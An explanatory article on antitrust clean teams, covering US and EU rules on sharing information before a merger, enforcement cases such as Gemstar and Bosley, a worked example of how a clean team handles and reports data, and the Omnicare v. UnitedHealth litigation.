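# Antitrust clean teams: how rival firms exchange sensitive data, and what that suggests for evaluating a rival's AI models

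## What a clean team is and why rival firms need one

A clean team is a small group of people who study a competitor's confidential data for a company, on condition that those who set the company's prices and strategy never see that data. Its members are often outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, sometimes joined by employees who have no say in how the company competes. Companies mostly set up clean teams when they plan to merge with or buy a rival, and the rest of the company gets only reports that lawyers have cleared. AI developers who had to evaluate one another's models without trusting one another would face a similar problem, and antitrust lawyers have worked on their version of it for decades.

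Suppose one lift manufacturer wants to buy another. To settle on a price, it has to know what the target charges, what each lift costs to build and which maintenance contracts run out next year, because a business whose best contracts are about to expire is worth less than its accounts suggest. Meanwhile, the two firms are bidding against each other for the same buildings, and they must keep doing so until the deal closes, which may take months. If a regulator blocks the deal or the financing falls through, the buyer will still be competing against the target, but with detailed knowledge of its prices.

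The seller has reasons beyond the law to worry about sharing confidential information. Naughton (2006), in *Gun-Jumping and Premerger Information Exchange*, points out that this information flows mainly from seller to buyer during merger planning, so the seller will ask whether it would regret the disclosure if the deal collapsed. He adds that this can lead the seller to champion the antitrust laws and even overstate the legal risk. But the seller has to share some information, because the buyer needs it to value the business and both sides need to plan how to combine their operations.

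*Competitively sensitive information* is non-public information, such as current or future prices, costs, customer terms and plans, that would help a rival predict a firm's conduct. The seller puts its documents in a *data room*, a controlled store that is now usually online. A *firewall* is the set of rules and access controls that stops information passing from one group of people to another, within a firm or between firms. *Gun-jumping* is when merging firms act as one, or the buyer takes control, before the law allows the deal to close. The Department of Justice (2003), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Federal Trade Commission, has used this informal term in a court complaint.

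An ordinary non-disclosure agreement would do little for the lift manufacturers. It stops the data from leaving the firm that receives them, but that firm's head of sales, who could use them against the target, may be as free to read them as the finance director. A clean team agreement also restricts who inside the receiving firm can see the data. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised in 2018 that a clean team may share sensitive data among its own members and with outside consultants, and that nobody responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy should belong to it.

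### The legal rules

In the United States, the older of the two main rules is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Firms that have signed a merger agreement remain separate until the deal closes. If they fix prices or divide up customers before then, they break section 1 as any other competitors would, and courts condemn such agreements without asking how much harm they did. Courts usually apply a gentler test, the "rule of reason", to an exchange of information. They consider whether the exchange harms competition and whether a legitimate business purpose outweighs the harm. Even if it does, as Naughton explains, the firms can lose if they had a reasonable alternative that would have done less harm. A clean team addresses that last point fairly directly, because it lets the buyer value the target without showing the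 sensitive data to the buyer's sales staff.

The other rule comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Firms that plan a large enough merger must notify the two federal agencies and then wait. The law firm Akerman's *FTC Imposes Record "Gun Jumping" Penalty For Illegal Pre-Merger Conduct* (2025) gives the waiting period as 30 days, or longer if the agency asks for more information. Before the Act, companies could complete what officials called "midnight mergers" with no public notice and then drag out the litigation. Customers paid for the lost competition in the meantime, and by the time a court ruled against the merger, it was hard to undo. So the buyer may not start running the target during the waiting period.

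Section 1 applies to every deal until it closes, while the waiting-period rule applies only to deals that firms must report to the government, and only until the waiting period ends. Under section 1, the government has to show harm to competition. A buyer that takes control during the waiting period breaks the law even without such harm, and the fine grows each day. Naughton notes that sharing information doesn't usually breach the waiting-period rule by itself, because it transfers no control, though it can make a transfer of control much easier. The FTC can also act under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and covers somewhat more conduct than section 1.

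European law has a similar pair of rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the EU Merger Regulation bars firms from putting a notifiable merger into effect until the European Commission has cleared it. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*, an information exchange falls under the Merger Regulation rather than Article 101 if it is directly related to the acquisition and necessary to carry it out.

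In the Commission's view, a firm can be party to a concerted practice merely by requesting or accepting a rival's sensitive data, so a buyer can't defend itself by pointing out that it gave nothing in return. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains that the Commission generally presumes acceptance unless the recipient publicly distances itself or reports the matter to the authorities. The guidelines on Article 101 that the European Commission (2023) published that July also recommend clean teams, for the first time according to Van Bael & Bellis (2023), who found the advice regrettably short. The practice is older than the guidelines, and Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* traces it to merger work, citing the Commission's decision on Altice's purchase of PT Portugal.

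### Why knowledge alone can raise prices

Antitrust law is concerned with what rival firms know about each other, even before they act on it. Customers benefit from knowing prices, but sharing them among rival sellers can weaken competition, because price competition in a market with few sellers depends heavily on secret discounts.

In an invented example, two sellers share ten customers equally. Each customer buys one unit a month at a price of 100, and a unit costs 80 to make, so each seller earns 5 × 20 = 100 a month. One seller then quietly offers 95 to some of the other's customers and wins three of them, which raises its monthly profit to 5 × 20 + 3 × 15 = 145. If the rival takes a year to find out, the discount brings in an extra 540 before any response. But if the rival notices within a month and cuts its own price to 95 for everyone, they split the market equally again at 95, and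 each earns 5 × 15 = 75 a month. The discounter gains 45 in the first month and then earns 25 a month less than it did before the discount. A seller who knows that its rival is watching will probably not offer the discount, so customers keep paying 100 even though the sellers never agreed on a price.

The FTC applied similar reasoning to a real exchange between competitors. Its *Analysis to Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) distinguishes between talks that turn into a conspiracy, exchanges that help rivals coordinate without an explicit agreement, and knowledge that lets a firm compete less hard. The last requires no coordination. A firm that knows its rival won't open a branch in some city, or won't discount below a certain level, has less reason to do so itself.

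*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studied the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete, where the antitrust authority unintentionally ran something close to an experiment. Concrete can travel only about twenty miles by mixer lorry before it hardens, so typically fewer than five plants can serve a given building site. Producers posted rigid list prices and then gave customers large confidential discounts, commonly 25% or more. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged, hoping builders would shop around and push prices down. It collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. For each site it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late.

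Average prices of the two grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation ran at 1 to 2 per cent. The effect was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where four plants supplied almost the whole local market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994, after the first figures appeared on 8 April. The deepest discounts disappeared and firms' prices converged. The spread around the mean fell from as much as 30 per cent early on to about 2 to 4 per cent by the end of the data.

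Albaek and colleagues looked for more innocent explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete output in 1994 was almost 20 per cent higher than in 1993, but still below its 1991 level. A shortage of capacity is unlikely, because plants had run at only about 41 per cent of capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement, the main raw material, became cheaper.

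The three economists acknowledge that their data are thin. They had seven quarterly observations, no region without publication to compare against, and no prices from before January 1994, because the Council refused them access to its earlier figures. The regional pattern partly makes up for this. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much, which is roughly what one would expect if publication caused the increase. The Council stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen.

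A data room could be worse than the Danish newsletter in some respects. The newsletter carried averages that were three months old, and builders could read them too. A buyer's sales staff with access to the data room might find this month's offers with the customers' names attached, while the customers would see nothing. The staff could also believe what they read, because signed contracts leave little room for misreporting. Albaek and colleagues doubt that a trade association could have done the Council's job, because a firm that gives secret discounts has every reason to misreport them.

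### Computer Associates, Gemstar and Bosley

American enforcers worked out the duty to protect such data case by case. In 1998 the FTC objected to a merger between two makers of welded-seam aluminium tubes and to the sharing of customer-specific pricing plans between them. It warned that the sharing could have done more harm if the deal had fallen through. Three later cases settled more of the details.

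Computer Associates agreed in March 1999 to buy Platinum, a competing producer of software for mainframe computers, for $3.5 billion. The merger agreement barred Platinum from offering discounts of more than 20 per cent without Computer Associates' written approval. Platinum had routinely offered larger discounts before then, and discounts of up to 80 per cent were not uncommon. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2002), Computer Associates installed a vice president at Platinum's headquarters to
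 review proposed discounts. Platinum's sales staff sent him forms that named the customer, the product, the list price, the proposed discount and the reason for it, and he approved or rejected each deal. Some of the sales staff stopped offering the larger discounts. Platinum did not limit how Computer Associates could use the information on the forms or who at Computer Associates could see it.

The companies paid $638,000 to settle, and Computer Associates accepted conditions on future acquisitions. It could see a target's pending bids only where they mattered to the valuation, and only under a non-disclosure agreement that kept the bids from employees directly involved in marketing, pricing or selling competing products. If a bid was too small to matter, an independent agent had to collect the information. This arrangement is recognisably a clean team, although the Department of Justice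 didn't use the term. The Department still allowed the ordinary promises that a seller makes to protect the value of the business, such as a promise to take on no large new investments without the buyer's consent.

Gemstar and TV Guide sold on-screen programme guides to cable and satellite companies, and for one major type of cable system they were the only two established suppliers. They began to coordinate before they had agreed to merge. In June 1999, while they were discussing a joint venture, a TV Guide executive wrote in a memo that both sides saw the need to "slow roll" two large customers, meaning to stall negotiations until the firms could act together. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2003), the firms then divided customers between them. TV Guide gave Gemstar its rate card and unsent drafts of contracts, and Gemstar returned at least two of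 the drafts with comments. Eight customers signed on the terms the two firms had agreed on.

The government never challenged the merger, but the firms paid the maximum civil penalty, $5,676,000, and had to let the affected customers cancel their contracts. Firms can therefore be penalized for what they do before a merger closes, even if the merger is lawful. Here too, the settlement let the company obtain information on a target's pending contracts for valuation, subject to confidentiality and limits on its use.

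In both cases the data served a larger scheme to control prices. The Bosley case shows how enforcers treat an exchange without such a scheme. Bosley was the largest US manager of surgical hair-transplant practices, and its parent company agreed in 2012 to buy a competitor, Hair Club, for $163.5 million. While reviewing the deal, FTC staff found that the chief executives of Bosley and Hair Club had exchanged confidential information for at least four years, including price floors, discounts, future products and plans to open or close facilities. The FTC (2013) let the acquisition go ahead but brought a case under section 5 over the exchange alone. It alleged no agreement on prices and no early takeover. According to the FTC, Bosley regarded the conversations as business as usual and indicated that it had similar ones with other competitors.

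The order that Bosley accepted prohibits it from giving such information to competitors or asking them for it, except where reasonably necessary in "legally supervised due diligence". Clean teams operate within that exception. According to the FTC, the chief executives' exchange was indefensible because it served no legitimate business purpose and went directly between the two people best placed to act on the information.

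All three cases settled, with no admission of a violation and no court test of the evidence. Naughton complained in 2006 that the ten enforcement actions of the previous fifteen years had all ended in such settlements and alleged fairly egregious conduct, so they gave lawyers little help with less clear-cut questions. FTC staff filled part of this gap with guidance in 2018. They treat clean teams as one of several safeguards, none of which guarantees safety, and warn that they may open a separate investigation if they find that merging firms did not follow their own protocols.

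Companies still make basic mistakes. In January 2025 three oil producers, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million to settle gun-jumping charges. Gibson Dunn (2025) reports that this was a record, although Gemstar and TV Guide had paid about the same amount two decades earlier. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6 Million Civil Penalty to Settle Gun-Jumping Charges* (2025) lists the allegations, including that XCL had "unfettered" access to EP's competitively sensitive information.

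## How a clean team works, from the agreement to the destruction of the data

A clean team is meant to prevent the kind of access that XCL allegedly had to EP's data. Lawyers decide in advance who may see each document, what those people may do with it and what they may tell their colleagues. They then check that everyone follows these rules until the last copy is destroyed. The most practical official advice is probably a post that FTC staff published in March 2018. According to the law firm WilmerHale, it largely repeats what experienced lawyers were already telling their clients, but it is short and sticks to steps that firms can carry out. Most clean team agreements stay private, but companies in British takeovers publish theirs online, and several recent ones show how firms turn this advice into contracts.

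Take two invented suppliers of industrial cleaning chemicals, Alder and Birch. Each has 40 customers, and 12 of those customers buy from both firms. Alder and Birch are considering a merger and want to know how much they would save each year by sharing lorries and buying raw materials together. Alder's sales file has 40 rows, and three of them look like this:

| Customer | Tonnes a year | Price per tonne | Contract ends | Deliveries a year |
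|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Dairy | 500 | $820 | March | 50 |
| Marsh Laundry | 240 | $860 | November | 24 |
| Port Brewery | 900 | $775 | June | 60 |

Birch has a similar file, in which Hill Dairy buys 400 tonnes a year at $790 a tonne. If Alder's head of sales saw that row, she would know that Birch was charging the dairy $30 less than Alder was, and when Birch's contract ran out.

### Sorting the documents

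The firm that owns the documents sorts them, since it knows best which facts would hurt it in a rival's hands. In the agreement that Intertek, a British testing and inspection company, signed with the investment firm EQT, whichever side shares a document must indicate whether it contains clean team information (Intertek, 2026). The ordinary confidentiality agreement covers other confidential documents.

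The parties can attach a list of sensitive information to reduce the guesswork. The list in Atlas Holdings' *Clean Team Agreement* (2025), from its bid for the banknote printer De La Rue, includes production and sales volumes, marketing and strategic plans, non-public prices and costs, and the state of negotiations with customers, including records of wins and losses. It covers recent, current and proposed figures. It also covers products on which the two sides might compete in future, and products upstream or downstream of De La Rue's own.

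Some documents are too sensitive even for a clean team that includes employees. Advanced Medical Solutions' *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) lets the target mark certain regulatory information "Outside Counsel Only", so that only a separate external team may read it. The clause covers information that would be sensitive in the hands of a competitor that later made a rival offer, because British takeover rules can oblige a target to give a later bidder whatever it gave the first.

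FTC staff advise the disclosing firm to share as little as the task requires, to mask customers' identities and to consider hiring an independent agent to collect and combine the data. Alder and Birch therefore delete prices and contract dates, which the clean team doesn't need to plan lorry routes. The team does need to recognise the 12 customers that buy from both firms, so an agent replaces each customer's name with a code that is the same in both files. The agent also replaces each address with its distance from each firm's depot. The team receives 80 rows, each with a code, two distances, the number of deliveries a year and the cost of a delivery. It also learns what each firm pays for caustic soda, their main raw material. If Alder were buying Birch and had to value its contracts, the prices and end dates would have to stay in, and the later steps would matter more.

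Mistakes in sorting are hard to correct. If someone at Birch files a price list as an ordinary document, the clean team controls don't apply to it and Alder's whole deal team can read it. FTC staff warn that bidders may be able to combine several documents to work out something the seller meant to hide. They tell sellers to check schedules added to the data room later, and to redact more carefully in a market with only a few well-known firms.

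Sellers also decide when to release each document. According to the Practising Law Institute (2020), a US body that trains lawyers, they often keep the more sensitive material out of the data room until they confirm that a bid is serious. FTC staff describe a similar pattern, in which many bidders see a little at first and the few who remain see more, under stronger safeguards. Sometimes a buyer's operational staff need to see something sensitive before the firms sign, for instance when much of the price is for the target's technology. The law firm Kramer Levin recommends waiting as long as practical before showing it to them. It suggests that a spoken presentation may be better than documents, which the seller would have to get back afterwards.

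Lawyers disagree about whether firms can share more data as a deal progresses. Kramer Levin argues that firms can relax the restrictions for genuine integration planning once regulators have approved the deal and closing is imminent, because the restrictions exist largely to keep the firms competing if the deal collapses. Naughton thought that the law may allow more sharing before signing than after it, because the buyer often needs the data to set a price, and the people who read them tend to be fewer and further from daily business. Both could be right, since the firms become less likely to remain rivals as closing approaches, but more people want the data. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission treats neither stage as safer and expects firms to reassess throughout the process what the acquisition requires.

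### Signing the agreement and vetting the members

Firms normally sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement first and add the clean team agreement before exchanging more sensitive data. Intertek and EQT signed the two agreements on 17 and 22 May 2026. According to the New York City Bar Association's *Model Form Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2023), competitors who set up a clean team will often also sign a "common interest agreement", which lets their lawyers work together, and they should coordinate its terms with those of the confidentiality agreement.

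The contract limits what members may do with the data as well as whom they may tell. Under the *Clean Team Agreement* between the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown and a consortium of bidders, the bidders receive information for a set of "Designated Matters" and may use or share the sensitive part only as the agreement prescribes. Suppose the permitted purpose is to estimate savings from joint delivery and purchasing. An Alder employee who used Birch's delivery data to plan a sales campaign would then break the agreement even if he told no one what he had seen, though he would be hard to catch.

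Sellers can narrow the permitted use further. A note in the New York City Bar Association's form suggests that a seller may want to limit use of the data to a "negotiated" transaction, so that a buyer can't use it for a hostile bid if the seller's board rejects its offer. The note cites a 2012 Delaware dispute between Martin Marietta and Vulcan, two producers of building materials.

Much of the wording in clean team agreements is boilerplate, though the rules on membership vary more. The US investment firm Tinicum signed a *Clean Team Agreement* with the British engineering company Senior, and its opening clauses match those in Intertek's almost word for word, so the lawyers probably worked from a common form.

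Döhler, a German producer of food and drink ingredients, and Treatt, a British one, describe themselves as actual or potential competitors. Treatt's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) allows Döhler's team to include outside advisers, such as lawyers, accountants and economists. It also allows named employees if they take no part, at Döhler or any company it controls, in day-to-day commercial or strategic operations in the activities where the two firms compete or might compete. Each employee must sign an acknowledgement and deliver it to Treatt, but outside advisers don't have to, presumably because they already owe professional duties of confidence.

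That rule would allow a Döhler manager who sets prices for a product that Treatt doesn't sell and isn't likely to start selling. Read literally, the FTC staff's advice would exclude her, since it makes no exception for people who price unrelated products. The European Commission goes further and defines a clean team as people with no involvement in the firm's "commercial operations". Van Bael & Bellis consider this too broad, because almost any function in a company arguably relates to its commercial operations.

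The difference matters for Alder's purchasing manager, who knows the caustic soda market better than anyone else in the firm and would like to join the team. The FTC staff's wording might admit him, because he doesn't set Alder's selling prices. The Commission's wording and a clause like Treatt's would both exclude him, because he buys for products on which Alder and Birch compete. Counsel would be wise to refuse him under any of the three, because he would learn what Birch pays for its main raw material, and he bargains with suppliers of that material every month.

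American and European officials also use the term "clean team" slightly differently. For the Commission, a clean team consists of people inside the firm, and an independent outsider who handles the data is a "trustee". FTC staff also distinguish clean teams from outside consultants, but they expect the two to work together, and the published contracts put employees and outsiders in a single team. The Commission says members must follow "strict confidentiality protocols", and leaves vetting, downloads and destruction to those protocols. Its advice covers more situations than that of the FTC staff, who wrote about acquisitions, mergers and joint ventures. Bird & Bird point out that firms can use clean teams under the Commission's guidelines for any kind of cooperation between competitors, such as joint production or a purchasing alliance. The US position may change, as the Department of Justice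 and the FTC have jointly asked for views on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) responded to that request.

FTC staff want outside counsel to vet every member, including people who join later, and to confirm that their jobs wouldn't let them misuse the data. Job titles aren't enough to confirm this, because a "finance analyst" may prepare tax returns or attend the weekly pricing meeting. Counsel has to ask what each person does and depends on truthful answers. Birch can ask Alder to guarantee those answers in the contract, so that a false one would be a breach.

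Cost also affects who joins the team. The law firm Jones Day notes in *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges During M&A Due Diligence* that outside consultants give significant protection but can be expensive. Employees without competitive duties cost less, and retired employees are another option because they no longer have a role in the business. Lawyers disagree about whether current employees should read a rival's data at all. Alder and Birch choose two outside consultants, along with a retired fleet manager from Birch and a tax accountant from Alder.

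### Reading and analysing the data

Once counsel has approved the members, an administrator gives their accounts access to the restricted folder. The Intertek agreement allows access only to members of the relevant clean team, and only after the parties have completed the agreed entry procedure. This keeps other colleagues out, provided that the administrator has the correct list of members.

FTC staff advise sellers to prohibit anyone with access from downloading or e-mailing confidential information. This rule probably protects more against carelessness than malice. For example, a team member might save a spreadsheet to a shared folder to finish it at home, and the sales department might find it there. FTC staff also tell the receiving firm to check that its employees haven't saved such files on accessible shared drives, which would be unnecessary if download bans always worked. Software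 also can't stop a member from photographing the screen or copying figures by hand. For paper documents, Kramer Levin cites an American Bar Association handbook that describes an older method, in which the firms keep the papers in a secure place, may require readers to sign in and out, and don't let anyone copy the papers or take them away.

A ban on downloads can get in the way of the work. Nobody can plan lorry routes for 68 customers just by looking at a table on a screen. The firms have to give the team either a workspace inside the data room where it can run calculations, or a copy of the data on the consultants' own computers. If they choose the copy, the consultants' security matters as much as the data room's.

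Alder and Birch's team makes three estimates. The first is how much the firms would save by combining deliveries to their 12 shared customers. Alder makes 600 deliveries a year to these customers and Birch makes 480. If the same lorries carried both firms' products, 700 trips would replace the current 1,080. At $250 a trip, the firms would save 380 × $250 = $95,000 a year.

The other 56 customers buy from only one of the firms, but ten of them are closer to the other firm's depot. Each of the ten takes 40 deliveries a year, and each delivery would cost $60 less from the nearer depot, so the saving is 10 × 40 × $60 = $24,000 a year.

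For raw materials, the team compares what the firms pay for caustic soda. Alder pays $400 a tonne, while Birch pays $415 and buys 8,000 tonnes a year. If Birch could buy at Alder's price, it would save $15 a tonne, or $120,000 a year. The three estimates add up to $239,000 a year.

Using a consultant to do these calculations doesn't make an unlawful exchange lawful, and the consultant can be liable too. The European Commission explains that a third party can be liable for passing sensitive information between competitors if it intends to contribute to their anticompetitive aims and either knows what they are doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

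### What the boards receive

The team's draft report sets out all three estimates and the calculations behind them, and a lawyer reads it before anyone outside the team does. FTC staff advise that any report to other business staff should contain only "blinded, aggregated versions" of the sensitive information. They list the legal review among the receiving firm's tasks, so the reviewer may well be that firm's counsel. Counsel for the firm that supplied the data might be better at spotting a figure that reveals sensitive information. Jones Day expects the lawyers to also redact the report where necessary.

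The lawyer should notice that the caustic soda estimate in this draft could reveal Alder's price. Birch's directors know that Birch buys 8,000 tonnes at $415 a tonne. They could divide the $120,000 estimate by 8,000, get $15 a tonne, and work out that Alder pays $400. The lawyer removes the separate figures and turns the total into a range, but whether a combined figure hides its parts depends on what else the reader knows.

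Both boards then receive the same page. It gives an annual saving of $220,000 to $260,000 from fuller lorries, shorter routes and cheaper raw materials, without a figure for each. It also lists the main assumptions, such as that customers will accept combined deliveries. It contains no customer names or codes, no routes and no unit costs.

This protection makes the report less useful. The directors can't see that half of the saving depends on a supplier giving Birch the price that Alder pays, which is the estimate a sceptical director would most want to question. Counsel could restore the proportion, but Birch's board could then work out Alder's price, at least roughly. FTC staff offer no formula for this choice and say only that whether safeguards are adequate depends on the facts of each case.

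The European Commission recommends much the same flow of information. Its guidelines describe clean teams and trustees as a way to ensure that cooperating firms exchange data only in aggregated form and only with people who need it. When several firms combine their data in a pool, each should in principle see only its own information and the final aggregate. The firms can appoint a trustee to run the pool under strict confidentiality rules.

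A director's questions may put the clean team in an awkward position, because answers given in conversation skip counsel's review. The Commission's advice on meetings between competitors would be useful here. The Commission recommends that firms check the agenda beforehand, keep to it, consider bringing a competition lawyer and circulate accurate minutes soon afterwards. If someone reveals sensitive information anyway, the others should object at once and have their objection recorded. If the discussion continues, they should leave and make their reason obvious. At a board presentation, a lawyer could similarly stop a question before the consultant answers it.

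### Audit, destruction and failed deals

Counsel has to monitor the arrangement from the first exchange of documents. If a lawyer finds an improper exchange during the waiting period, FTC staff say she should tell the firms to stop it immediately, then establish how much information got out and whether anyone used it. They also advise her to report the exchange to the FTC before its staff find the documents themselves. In Kramer Levin's view, written procedures can help a firm fend off charges, but only if the firm follows them scrupulously.

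Good records can also help an innocent firm. In *Eturas*, a 2016 judgment that the European Commission cites, the EU's Court of Justice gave examples of how a firm can rebut the inference that it knew what a message contained, such as by proving that the addressee never received the message or never looked at the relevant part. A data room log showing that nobody in Alder's sales department opened Birch's file would be similar evidence, though it wouldn't show whether a team member had told a salesman what the file contained.

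When the bidding is over, everyone who received confidential information must destroy it as the agreements require. FTC staff tell sellers to make the instructions clear, include penalties or other consequences for a breach, and follow up. They also recommend requiring bidders to destroy any internal analysis based on the data. This is sensible because a chart of Birch's delivery costs would be about as useful to Alder as the original spreadsheet. Birch can close its own data room, but it will mostly have to trust Alder to remove the data from notebooks, laptops and e-mail.

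Penalties work only if the seller discovers the breach. A court can order a firm to stop using confidential information or to pay damages. But Birch would have trouble proving that it lost a customer because somebody at Alder remembered a number, and even more trouble calculating the loss.

If Alder and Birch merge, they no longer need to keep secrets from each other. If the merger collapses, the team's members and their notes become the main concern. The consultants delete their files and move on to other clients, but they must still keep what they learned about Alder and Birch confidential. The fleet manager goes back to retirement. The tax accountant destroys her notes and returns to her job at Alder, but she still remembers that Birch pays $415 for caustic soda. If Alder moved her to the pricing department a month later, she would have a fair idea of how low Birch could bid.

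Before handing anything over, Birch could insist that Alder keep its team members out of pricing and sales jobs for a year if the deal fails. A year is probably long enough if they saw a raw-material price that Birch renegotiates annually, but too short if they saw a five-year supply contract or a plan for a new product. The restriction may discourage ambitious employees from joining the team, because they won't want to give up a promotion for one deal.

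### What software enforces and what people have to do

Software can enforce only a few of these controls, all of which concern the data room. The rest depend on someone's promise or judgment.

| Control | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved accounts can open the folder | Software | The administrator adds the wrong person |
| Members can't download or e-mail files | Software | A member photographs the screen |
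| The data room logs each visit | Software | The log doesn't show what a reader did next |
| Access ends when the deal does | Software | Copies and notes exist elsewhere |
| The disclosing firm sorts and masks the data | Judgment | Someone mislabels a price list |
| Counsel vets the members | Judgment, and honest answers | A job title hides a role in pricing |
| Members use the data only for the deal | Promise | A member uses them and tells nobody |
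| Counsel clears the report | Judgment | A reader works backwards from a total |
| Recipients destroy data and analyses | Promise | Someone keeps a notebook |
| Members stay out of certain jobs | Promise | A member gives informal advice |

Even the software depends partly on people, since an administrator has to switch off downloads and set each account's permissions, and the log is of little use unless somebody reads it. Sorting the data, vetting members and clearing reports also rely on people, but they leave documents that a regulator or the other firm's counsel can check later. But there may be no evidence if a member misuses what she remembers or keeps a notebook that she promised to destroy.

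## Vetted employees or outsiders only: two views of who may read the data

Nobody can inspect what a clean team member remembers, so the choice of members matters a lot. Some lawyers would admit employees if their jobs don't involve pricing, sales or strategy and counsel supervises them. Others would admit only outsiders, because an employee who has read a rival's prices still knows them when she returns to her regular job. Alder, the invented chemical supplier, put its tax accountant on the team that studied Birch's data. Under the second view, it would have hired an outsider instead.

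### The case for vetted employees

A rival's price list harms competition only when somebody uses it to compete. An Alder tax accountant doesn't quote prices or bid for contracts, so she has little opportunity to misuse Birch's data. She also knows how Alder records its costs and can tell when two figures aren't comparable, which an outsider might take weeks to learn. If she breaks the rules, Alder can dismiss her, and Birch can hold Alder to any guarantees it made about her job.

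American courts sort people in a similar way when rivals sue each other. Each side has to hand over confidential documents, and the court can issue a *protective order* that limits who may see them. When a court refuses someone access, it is usually because they take part in *competitive decision-making*, meaning their firm's choices on pricing, products or strategy in light of what rivals do. Under that test, an in-house lawyer who handles only employment disputes should be allowed access, but another lawyer at the same company who advises on bids should not.

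The main court authority for letting employees read a merger partner's data is *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2011. It matters more than a single case normally would because so few others exist. The trial judge, Pallmeyer (2009), found "virtually no case law" on when talks before a merger become anticompetitive.

### What UnitedHealth and PacifiCare exchanged

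In 2005 American health insurers were preparing for Medicare Part D, a new prescription-drug benefit for elderly and disabled people that would start on 1 January 2006. To offer a plan, an insurer had to show the government that it had contracts with enough pharmacies, including some that served nursing homes. Omnicare was the largest nursing-home pharmacy. That summer UnitedHealth and a smaller insurer, PacifiCare, were each negotiating with Omnicare while discussing a merger with each other.

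Insurers paid pharmacies a percentage of a drug's "average wholesale price", a published figure that works like the sticker price on a new car. The appeal judgment, *Omnicare, Inc. v. Unitedhealth Group, Inc* (Tinder, 2011), gave the example of a drug with a list price of $100 that a pharmacy buys for $78. In July 2005 UnitedHealth agreed to pay 12 per cent below the list price, or $88, which would leave Omnicare $10. In December Omnicare accepted PacifiCare's standard contract at 16 per cent below, or $84, which would leave it $6. Both insurers also paid a fee for each prescription, and PacifiCare's was lower too.

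The insurers had signed two confidentiality agreements. Under one, only UnitedHealth's due diligence team, which investigated PacifiCare before the purchase, could see confidential documents. The other created a "clean room" for highly confidential material, open only to a "clean team" drawn from the due diligence team. Skadden, PacifiCare's outside antitrust law firm, reviewed PacifiCare's documents before UnitedHealth saw any of them.

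PacifiCare shared very little at first. After a meeting on 9 June, a UnitedHealth official complained that he had too little information to draw any conclusions about PacifiCare's Part D plans. UnitedHealth then sent written questions. PacifiCare answered in general terms and sometimes withheld information because that was "what the attorneys permitted", but it disclosed that it expected an average discount of 16 per cent from pharmacies. On 28 June it added average high and low prices for its plans in a sample of regions. In all these exchanges, the judges found only one conversation about Omnicare itself, a remark that both insurers were having trouble reaching a contract with it.

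At the most delicate meeting, on 2 July, PacifiCare told Peter Frank, an actuary working for UnitedHealth, the national average of its planned Part D bids to the government. UnitedHealth was preparing its own bids at the time. The PacifiCare staff at the meeting were still involved in their company's bid, so Frank brought UnitedHealth's averages in a sealed envelope addressed to a PacifiCare executive who wasn't there. Frank withdrew from UnitedHealth's own dealings with the government over Part D, and later testified that he wouldn't have needed to if he had known what PacifiCare was going to tell him.

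Frank wrote a summary of the financial risks in PacifiCare's plans, leaving out the names of the people he had met. According to Tinder, PacifiCare's outside counsel removed what he considered competitively sensitive, and UnitedHealth's outside counsel then reviewed the summary before a handful of executives received it. Those executives did not include the person Omnicare identified as overseeing UnitedHealth's Part D pharmacy contracts. The firms signed their merger agreement on 6 July, four days after Frank's meeting.

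### What Omnicare alleged and why it lost

PacifiCare broke off talks with Omnicare eight days after signing its merger agreement with UnitedHealth, and in September the government approved PacifiCare's pharmacy network without Omnicare. In October an Omnicare executive asked UnitedHealth whether its contract with Omnicare would cover PacifiCare after the merger. UnitedHealth replied that PacifiCare would follow its own strategy throughout 2006. Omnicare returned to PacifiCare and signed PacifiCare's standard contract on 6 December without making a counter-offer. The merger closed two weeks later. In February UnitedHealth announced that it would leave its own contract with Omnicare and join PacifiCare's cheaper one.

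Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had formed a buyers' cartel. According to Omnicare, UnitedHealth learned during due diligence that PacifiCare expected to pay pharmacies less, and the two then agreed that PacifiCare would hold out for its low price while UnitedHealth signed an ordinary contract that it could later abandon. Omnicare relied heavily on a memo that executives of both companies began circulating in September, which suggested using PacifiCare's contracting subsidiary "as a stalking horse to obtain the best service and contracts". It estimated that the merged company stood to gain between $130 million and $300 million.

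Pallmeyer dismissed the case without a trial, and the appeals court agreed with her. A plaintiff who has only circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy must produce something that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Evidence that fits lawful competition equally well isn't enough. PacifiCare already had an approved network by the time Omnicare came back, so it had its own reasons to bargain hard. The memo discussed options for the merged company and first circulated about a month after UnitedHealth had signed with Omnicare, so it is unlikely to have been the plan for a conspiracy. Omnicare also admitted at the appeal hearing that the supposed plan would have failed if Omnicare had refused to sign PacifiCare's contract.

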